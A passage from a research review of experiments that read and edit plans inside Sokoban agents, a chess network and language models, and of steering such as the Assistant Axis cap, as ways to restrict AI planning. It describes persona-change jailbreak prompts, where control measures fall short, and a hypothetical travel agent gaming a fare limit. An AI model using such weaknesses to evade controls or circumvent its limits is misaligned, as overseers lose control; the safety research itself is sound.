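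The same paper examined a smaller DRC, with one layer and one pass per move, which also paces. It makes only short-term plans and does much worse on levels that need long ones. This smaller network was trained from scratch, so the result does not show that anyone could shorten the plans of an existing network.

Restricting the number of passes during training might not help much either if the network has enough layers. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, a network with nine layers and one pass eventually did slightly better on medium-difficulty levels than one with three layers and three passes (94% against 91.5%).

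### The planning procedure step by step

Bush and colleagues could read and change the plan, but they did not work out how the weights build it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this for another DRC agent. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

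Suppose a box stands at the left end of a straight corridor, with a target four squares to its right. The network builds a plan for it in this way:

1. **Start.** Some weights respond to boxes and targets. They switch on the "box right" channel at the box's own square and at the square just before the target.
2. **Extend.** Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy a high value from one square to the next. One set works forwards from the box and another backwards from the target, and the two halves meet in the middle.
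3. **Prune.** Walls produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow from the last junction.
4. **Choose.** If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each direction's channel suppresses the others. The route with the higher values survives.
5. **Read out.** The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own movement. Next-action channels pick out the direction at the square where the agent is standing, and a last group spreads this direction over the whole board for the final layers to turn into a move.

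The extension kernels are weighted towards straight lines, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. They also encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model. The planner and world model therefore share some weights, so an engineer could not replace one and keep the other. Some path channels hold moves more than ten steps ahead, so the network can plan to send two boxes across the same square at different times.

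The team tested their account by editing each group of channels at 10,000 moves and counting how often the agent switched to a move they had chosen.

| Channels edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored poorly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one. Edits that used probe vectors succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement, less often than edits to the channels. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

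Edits closer to the output were more reliable but less useful. Changing the last group of channels amounts to picking the agent's next move, which ordinary software could do by overriding the network's choice. Changing a box's route can affect many later moves, which overriding a single move cannot do, but about one in seven of these edits failed to change even the next move.

### Removing parts of the planning procedure

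Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to remove plan information by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

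This comes closer to limiting what the agent can plan than redirecting a box does. But a lower solve rate could mean that the agent now makes short, sound plans or long, broken ones. The difference matters for safety because an agent with short, sound plans can still do simple jobs properly, while one with broken plans may push boxes into corners, which can't be undone in Sokoban.

Another edit turned the negative values at obstacles into positive ones, so that the network could no longer prune dead ends from its search. In the example shown, the plan then ran straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the edit stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The edit weakened the agent's search by removing its ability to give up a bad plan, which its operators would probably want it to keep.

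Reading the procedure also showed that the network settles on whichever route connects first. This is usually the shorter one, because routes grow at a fixed speed. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so shorter routes also earned more. The team preloaded the agent's memory with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each needing two more squares. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route instead needed three more squares, the agent took the shorter one. Ordinary testing would have missed this preference, because on most levels the agent behaves as if it preferred short routes, and only someone who understood the mechanism would have thought to run this test.

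### Would weaker kernels make shorter plans?

The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans fade out. Each extension of a route passes on a slightly weaker value, until the route disappears before it reaches the box. On a zigzag level of adjustable size, the agent succeeded up to 15 × 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory, including the extension kernels, by 1.2. With this change, the agent solved the zigzag level up to 25 × 25 and another level up to 40 × 40.

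The paper's main text says that scaling some of the network's weights by 1.4 let the agent solve the 40 × 40 level, but its appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Either way, multiplying those weights by one number made an existing network plan further ahead.

A factor below 1 might then make it plan less far. In a simplified version of the process, a route starts with value 1, keeps a fraction r of its value at each square, and disappears when it falls below 0.2:

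value after n squares = (s × r)ⁿ

Here s is the factor by which an engineer scales the weights. With r = 0.9, the route reaches 15 squares when s = 1, 28 when s = 1.05, and only 4 when s = 0.8. If the real network behaved like this, an engineer could increase or decrease its planning depth by changing one number, even though nobody had designed the network to have such a setting.

Taufeeque and colleagues report only factors above 1, and no follow-up appears to have tried a factor below 1. Using one to shorten the agent's plans may well cause problems or have little effect. The extension kernels also carry the negative values that prune dead ends, so weakening them might leave bad routes in place. A reach of four squares from each end would still join up a route of about eight, and more of the board comes within reach as the agent pushes the box. The same weights also maintain the whole memory,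 so the network may stop working before its plans get noticeably shorter.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could lower the factor gradually and record the solve rate separately for levels with short solutions and levels with long ones. If the agent kept solving the short levels but failed the long ones, the edit would have limited its planning. If both rates fell together, the edit would only have damaged the network.

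### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess plans are harder to recognise than Sokoban routes, which are lines on a board, because the opponent moves too. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without its external search. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not, assuming that these positions most require looking ahead.

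In one example puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third move of the line. The researchers replaced the activations on the square where this third move lands with those from a slightly altered position. On average, this cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, which would lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most important unrelated square cut the log-odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower the probability from 50% to about 37%. The choice of the first move therefore depends on information about a move that White can't make yet.

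The researchers also found some of the parts that carry this information. An attention head moves information between squares, and one head often moves it from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking those that trace what the piece could do after the third move cut the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

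The results so far concern a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined puzzles with two good lines and found that the network represents both. When Cruz corrupted the squares that belong to one line, the network often chose the other, just as the Sokoban agent switched plans when a wall appeared. A restriction that deletes the plan a network favours therefore also has to account for the alternative it represents.

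Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which seems to be near the network's limit. The head that carries information back from the third move is important in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but much less so in most others. Disabling it would therefore limit look-ahead in those puzzles but leave it almost intact in most others.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

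Even if an engineer finds the look-ahead and understands it, other parts of the network may determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same chess network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers overrode it in favour of moves that were safer for the player's king and pieces. In the set they studied most closely, 87.3% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice.

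Training had thus given the network a mild version of the ban on queen sacrifices from the Alignment Forum essay, but both steering and search could get around it. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network at one layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same edit, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 it had solved before. The usual external search, run on the unedited network, also found the discarded moves given enough time, though the last layer's preference slowed it down.

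A tendency inside a network can therefore make a class of plans rarer without removing the ability to find them, and adding more search can bring them back. Conversely, an edit to the look-ahead itself may have no effect, because later layers that can ignore a correct plan may also ignore an engineer's change to it.

A cruder way to weaken the network is to take its move from an earlier layer. Skipping the last layer lowers its rating from 2,268 to 1,670, and skipping the last three lowers it to 1,117. This requires no understanding of the network, but it weakens every kind of judgement at once, including the preference for safe play that the last layers add.

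### Redirecting a plan and limiting one

These agents expose most of the possible intervention points, though none of them exposes all.

| Intervention point | Edit | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or world model (maze) | Set one activation that tracks the cheese | The agent often walks to the edited location | Other parts of the network still track the real cheese |
| Plan (Sokoban) | Add "never" or an arrow to chosen squares | The agent takes the long route in up to 98.8% of levels | Someone must choose the squares in advance |
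| Search (Sokoban) | Scale up the weights that extend and store plans | The agent solves larger boards | Too large a factor makes the plan unstable |
| Search (chess) | Block heads that trace a future move's consequences | The correct move becomes much less likely | The heads probably have other uses too |
| Next action (Sokoban) | Set the direction of the next move | The agent obeys in up to 99.7% of cases | Ordinary software could override the move |

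Most of these edits change where the agent goes without making it worse at getting there. The Sokoban agent that takes the long route, for example, still solves the level. Only a few edits, such as erasing stored plans or blocking the chess heads, reduced the amount or quality of planning, and the researchers made those to test what a part does. They did not try to find a level of planning at which the agent is still useful but can no longer do some particular harmful thing, and their puzzles contain no harmful actions.

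The boards also made the work much easier than it would be elsewhere. Bush and colleagues could guess what a plan would look like because a Sokoban agent can only move in four directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues could label channels by eye because each one is a picture of the board. Researchers would have no similar help with a plan to book a hotel. The results seem to hold across several networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more agents of the same design, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without a DRC's memory. But even in the best-understood agent, 21 channels have no clear meaning, and the team can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Language models can play in grid worlds too, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains probes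 to read their plans.

None of these studies combined an internal edit with an action-level restriction, so none measured how much the edit would add to the restriction. Sokoban would be a convenient place to test this. Suppose that boxes must stay off a certain square, that a filter on moves misses 10% of the ways of pushing one there, and that an edit to the plan fails 19.4% of the time, as the best box-route edit did. If the two fail independently, a box gets through in about 2% of attempts, but if the edit fails on exactly the routes that the filter misses, the rate stays at 10% and the edit adds nothing. An agent that looks for another route whenever one is blocked could bring the rate closer to 10%, because the routes left open are the ones that both safeguards miss.

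## Experiments on plans inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time and is trained mostly to predict the next one, so it could in principle produce whole paragraphs without representing anything further ahead. If it does plan, the plan must be either in text it has already written, such as a list of steps, or in its activations. Researchers have looked for plans in activations mainly on tasks such as writing rhyming couplets and solving simple navigation puzzles, because they know roughly what a plan for these tasks would have to contain.

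### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans internally:

- **Forward planning:** the model has a representation of a later word, and this representation causes the model to write that word.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also shapes the words before it, so that they lead up to the later word.

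A model writing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" must select "accountant", or at least a word that starts with a vowel, before it can write "an" instead of "a". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant", the model meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

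Both conditions are about causes, so a probe can't establish either. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output far ahead, even though counting requires no plan.

Backward planning matters more than forward planning for anyone who wants to restrict plans. A model that only plans forward stores an answer early, while one that plans backward chooses its intermediate steps to suit a later one, as a travel agent does when booking a hotel near tomorrow's meeting.

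### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To look for a plan, they trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers using a very large number of units, few of which are active at once. Many of these units, called features, respond to a single recognisable concept. In simplified form, for an activation h:

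features: z = f(Ah + b)

imitated MLP output: Cz + d

The transcoder learns the numbers A, b, C and d, and f sets most of the features to zero. A researcher can suppress or strengthen one concept by changing one entry of z and passing the difference to the real model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed from "like a starving" to "a powerful". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green". They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the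 animal as much as the word.

In the carrot poem, the same edit had an effect at the line break but at no other token.

The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The team reports that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical.

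When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still planned a rhyme, because it already had "habit" as a second candidate. The Sokoban agents similarly switched to another route when researchers closed one. To prevent a line from rhyming at all, an engineer would have to suppress the rhyme itself as well as every word that fits it.

### Simple planning in Qwen-3

Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. In a similar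 test on "is" and "are", some of them could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The models had features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. Neither edit made much difference where the right word was "a", probably because "a" is the default and requires no planning.

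Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature pushes the output towards "an" directly. They repeated the edits while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passed through other features, including some that represent writing "a" or "an".

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time, but the upcoming rhyme had little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line ending led the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with normal rhyming rates of up to about 60%.

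This is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each line and asked the model to supply it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about as often after the original lines as after the lines it had written while steered. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. Some features did prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

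Hanna and Ameisen found that long-range planning is rare, possibly because ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan ahead. When a model learns to predict "accountant", the training text already contains the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own wrong choice. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may put more pressure on models to plan. Their finding may therefore not apply to agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. It also may not apply to models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

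### Planning in some tasks and not in others

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" began to affect the output only when the model was about to write that word, so Gemma apparently improvised the kind of line that Haiku plans.

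The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. The model normally writes the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6. A feature for the "2" was already active when the model was about to open the first bracket. Suppressing this feature made the model abandon the formula and write a function that called itself and gave wrong answers. In another task, suppressing a feature for the word "sort" made the model write a program that never sorted its list and failed its tests.

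The model had a good substitute for "rabbit", but here it had only a worse one, so the edit reduced what it could do. An engineer can't predict whether deleting a plan will have this effect without knowing what else the model might do. Nainani and colleagues also saw the model switch between planning and improvising within a single program, so an edit that works at one token may fail at the next because there is no plan to change.

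### Where a model reads the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about couplets. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3 family. Instead of training a transcoder, they took the difference between each model's average activations for the new rhyme and the old one, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

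The team then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. The model supplied the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as it supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines, and it did both more often than chance. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of backward planning in all the models.

Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because the two groups ran different tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of the line suggests the rhyme by itself. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line suggests the rhyme better than the original line does while the model is already being pushed towards that rhyme. That push could hide a modest difference between the lines. Their steering may also have been weaker, because their automatic search missed many rhyme features.

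Steering at the last word has a larger problem. The model stores the sound of the word it has just read there, so an edit may alter the output by changing how the model represents the first line, rather than by changing a plan. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places directly. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. The gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. On this evidence, many models might seem to keep a plan at the line break.

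They then used activation patching at all layers of one token, on pairs of prompts that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". The table gives the share of completions that rhymed with the prompt the activations came from.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

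Only Gemma-3-27B used what it stored at the line break. Patching the line break at layer 33 of 62, the most effective single layer, redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions. In earlier layers, only patches at the last word of the line worked. Around layer 30, those patches stopped working and patches at the line break started working, because attention heads had by then copied the rhyme from that word to the line break.

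Five of these heads accounted for most of the effect. Ma and Rui computed what each head would have produced if the last word alone had been different, and inserted those outputs at the line break. This redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate achieved by replacing the entire activation. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and patching the 15 heads that attended most strongly to the last word redirected the rhyme in only 32% of completions. With a simpler form of patching, changing one, two or three heads had almost no effect.

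These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A check with steering vectors for ten rhymes produced the same pattern in the three largest models, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

A company could therefore use a probe at the line break to predict how Qwen3-32B will end a couplet, but deleting what the probe detects would probably leave the rhyme unchanged, because the model goes back to the first line's rhyme word when it has to produce the rhyme. Engineers can still redirect the rhyme by intervening at that word, but they have to find where the model gets its information, which a probe doesn't identify. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) applies the same caution to stories, where activations that predict a future event may only contain information useful for the current sentence.

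### An agent on a grid

Agents that choose actions are closer to the systems that people want to restrict. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received a text map showing walls, its own position and a goal, and chose one step at a time.

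A decoder trained on the model's activations predicted the model's next action correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. From the activations before reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the next five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline for this five-action test because a route across an open grid often repeats the same move.

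The researchers then tried to change the predicted action by patching activations between two versions of each map. In the second version, the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the best move was different. They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, at several sets of tokens. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the predicted action.

Patching all layers together did change the action when the patch covered the text of the map or the token just before the answer. In 144 control cases where both versions had the same best move, the action stayed the same, so the patches were not simply breaking the model. But replacing the activations for the map at every layer replaces everything the model has computed about the map, which is hardly more selective than giving the model a different map.

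### The belief–action gap

A model can also have the right information and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in the same model, on a 9 × 9 grid where it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be. The team also worked out how much the model seemed to value each position, by finding the values that best explained its choices. They combined the two:

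belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both expectations use the probabilities that the probes assign to each position. In an example the team constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, because moving up was the better action given the agent's own information.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But after reasoning, probes located the model's exact position in only 13.1% of held-out cases, down from 34.8%. Reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with the information without making that information easier to read. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the researchers fitted the estimated values separately for the two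 stages and the values predicted few of the model's held-out actions. They predicted 45.2% after reasoning and 29.2% before it, and the latter is barely better than guessing.

Asking the model about its surroundings gives more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway. The team also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced an answer, to see which action it favoured. Its preference changed from a best move to a worse one in 161 instances, and in 66 of these all six of its reports about its surroundings stayed correct. Correcting a world model would not have prevented those mistakes, because any errors in it were not in the facts the researchers checked.

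### Changing activations and changing words

Okcu and colleagues then compared ways of changing the model's action. Some edits changed the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. Another added one sentence to the text, in which the model appeared to recheck the grid and name a different move as correct. After each edit, the researchers made the model answer immediately.

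| Edit | How often the answer became the intended action |
|---|---|
| Steer along a direction associated with an action | 3.6% |
| Steer along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a few dimensions with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replace the whole 12-token state | 20.8% at the best layer |
| Insert one sentence | 62.5% to 100% |

The sentence worked in every case where the model gave less than 70% probability to the action it would eventually have chosen, and in 62.5% of cases where it gave 95% or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the first sentence's effect came mostly from its content.

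The team also pasted reasoning from one position after the map of another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that suited the pasted reasoning, compared with 13% to 17% for the action it had chosen for the displayed map.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison favoured the inserted sentence, which always named the model's second choice, the easiest action to switch to. The edits to activations left all the earlier reasoning in place, and the model could still attend to it. At those 12 tokens, the researchers could read how decided the model was, but not which action it had decided on, which was the information they needed. They also had no direction known to control this model's actions, so they couldn't check whether their method of steering would have worked with a better one.

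Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model ignores these activations. Their negative result covers only the layers and edits they tried, on one small grid. A direction for a broad tendency, such as a model's character or attitude, may also behave differently from a direction for a single move.

### Written reasoning as an intervention point

If a model works out its plan in words, engineers can try to restrict the plan by editing the text. Suppose the travel agent writes that it will book a refundable business-class seat to get around a fare limit. Software could pause the agent, remove that step, and let it continue from the edited text. Editing text may work better than adding a steering vector because the model processes the text through every layer, and every later token can attend to it. The steering in the grid experiment pushed activations along one direction at a few tokens.

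Like checking a written plan, this is a behavioural safeguard. It reaches the plan without anyone finding a direction or choosing a layer. If it proves reliable, it weakens the case for internal intervention in models that reason in text, because some of the expected benefits of internal access would be available without it.

The grid experiment doesn't establish that this kind of intervention is reliable. The researchers made the model answer immediately after the inserted sentence, so it couldn't check the map again and reject the suggestion. An agent that continues reasoning might return to the step the software removed.

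It also seems easier to push the model towards a named action than to make it drop one. In the experiment with pasted reasoning, the team added an explicit instruction to disregard that reasoning. This changed the answer in 5.8% of cases and produced the intended action in 1.0%. Restrictions usually have to stop the model from following reasoning that is already written out, which this instruction failed to do.

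The model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When a decision later appeared in the text, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. Software that waits for a stated plan would therefore act after the choice had largely been made, although the success of the inserted sentences suggests that it could often still reverse that choice.

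### Plans over long tasks

The plans in these experiments cover one line of verse, a short program or a single move, but an agent that works for hours changes its plan many times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how plans become outdated on long tasks and how agents replan from faulty observations. Editing the initial plan might therefore have no effect on the plan the agent follows later.

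That paper proposes fixing a task contract at the start instead. The contract records the desired outcome, what is not part of the goal, what counts as evidence of success, and what the agent may do and on whose authority. For the travel agent, it might specify one return trip, a budget, and a confirmation from the airline. The plan can change as often as necessary while the contract stays the same. This is another behavioural safeguard. It checks the work against fixed terms, so it doesn't need to track a changing plan, but it will miss harms that the terms don't cover.

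### Reasoning that is not written out

Some experimental models reason without producing words. Normally, a model turns its final activation into a token and then reads that token as its next input. A latent reasoning model feeds the activation back in directly:

next input = g(final activation at this step)

Here g either leaves the activation unchanged or applies a learned transformation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two such systems. COCONUT gradually replaces written steps with activations during training, and CODI learns to compress written reasoning into them. In both systems, engineers no longer have any text to edit, so any restriction on the reasoning has to act on activations. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that training does not supervise these activations directly, so there is little reason to expect each one to match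 a step a person would recognise.

The activations may not contain the reasoning at all. *CALR* (2026) found that one such system's answers depended on the activations being present, but hardly at all on what they contained about the particular problem. In a second system, which used discrete codes instead of continuous activations, the part that produced the answer bypassed the codes and relied on the question, and its accuracy fell to 1% when the question was removed. Editing the supposed reasoning steps in either system would have been a poor way to change a plan, even though the designers had included those steps to hold one.

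In gpt-oss-20b, words changed the model's action, but edits to its activations mostly did not. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) describes a robot controller that gave the opposite result. The controller can take its commands either as language or as a plan in the form of activations. The plan successfully steered the robot. With the most informative of the language versions, the robot was physically capable of the task but largely did not follow the command.

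The robot's designers had built a channel for plans and trained the controller to act on the plans it received there. Researchers had to guess where gpt-oss-20b might have such a channel, because nobody had built one into it. A developer who wants a reliable place to restrict a language model's plans may have to train the model to use such a channel.

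## Experiments that change a language model's general dispositions

Engineers can also change a tendency that affects many plans, such as how honest a model is or how much weight it gives to the distant future. For example, they might make the travel agent more willing to admit that it booked the wrong date, whatever the trip. They don't have to find a plan first, which was the difficulty with gpt-oss-20b. But the edit guarantees less, because in the quantilizer model it changes only the base distribution. Some plans come up less often, but the edit doesn't limit how hard the system selects among the rest.

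### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

Researchers start with pairs of examples that differ, as far as possible, only in the tendency they want to change. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user now asked about it. The model answered each user twice, once with an instruction to report truthfully and once with an instruction to deflect. The team averaged the activations over each answer and trained a classifier to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones. The classifier's weights gave a direction very close to v, the average honest activation minus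 the average dishonest one.

If the honest answers average (5, 3) and the dishonest ones average (2, 3), the difference is (3, 0). The second number in the difference is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

The direction v also captures any other difference between the groups. If the honest answers are also longer, v will partly be a direction for length. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) describes this problem with a direction for long-term thinking. Answers about the long term also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, so the paper does not claim that its direction isolates time.

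### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied a broader tendency, asking whether a single direction measures how far a model has moved away from the character of a helpful assistant. A language model first learns to continue almost any text, which includes writing as almost any character. Later training teaches it to answer as the assistant.

Researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultants and editors to ghosts and oracles. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. Another model judged which answers were fully in character. The researchers then computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations for those answers from the average activations for ordinary assistant answers.

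Subtraction always produces some direction, so the team also looked for the main way the roles differ from one another, leaving out the ordinary assistant. In all three models, the roles ranged from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. When the team then placed the ordinary assistant on this scale, it was almost at the consultants' end.

Models can move along the axis without deliberate intervention. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable or the conversation was about the nature of AI. The further a model had moved from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. One reason is that the axis measures distance from the assistant, not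 harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

To set the cap, the team measured where 912,000 ordinary and role-played answers per model fell on the axis. They tried four percentiles of these positions as the minimum, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. The average assistant answer also falls roughly at this point.

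The researchers tested the cap with 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by changing the model's persona. Without a cap, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the persona. The team reports capping results for Qwen and Llama, where the best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its own summary.

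The team tried a range of layers and limits and chose those settings for their results on these tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts. Even from the lowest starting rate, 65.3%, a 60% reduction would leave harmful answers to about 26% of the prompts.

A cap that preserves a model's capabilities also preserves its ability to plan. The cap makes the model less likely to act as a character who would pursue a harmful plan. But if the model would pursue such a plan while acting as an ordinary assistant because its training rewarded doing so, there is no reason to expect the cap to prevent it.

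### The English cap in other languages

A cap also depends on the inputs used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise doesn't explain the gap between Swahili and English.

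Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's ordinary state in each language with the English cap. English was above the cap, and all 30 other languages were below it. The cap is meant to act only when a model drifts, but for a Swahili speaker it would also act on ordinary requests, so it would steer the model constantly.

The team inferred this from the activations and did not run the cap, so the effect on answers is unknown, though it may be mild. When they steered the model towards the assistant in nine languages, the rate of harmful help on adversarial prompts fell from 51.1% to 22.9% at one of the stronger settings. At high strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis.

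### Emotion representations and misconduct

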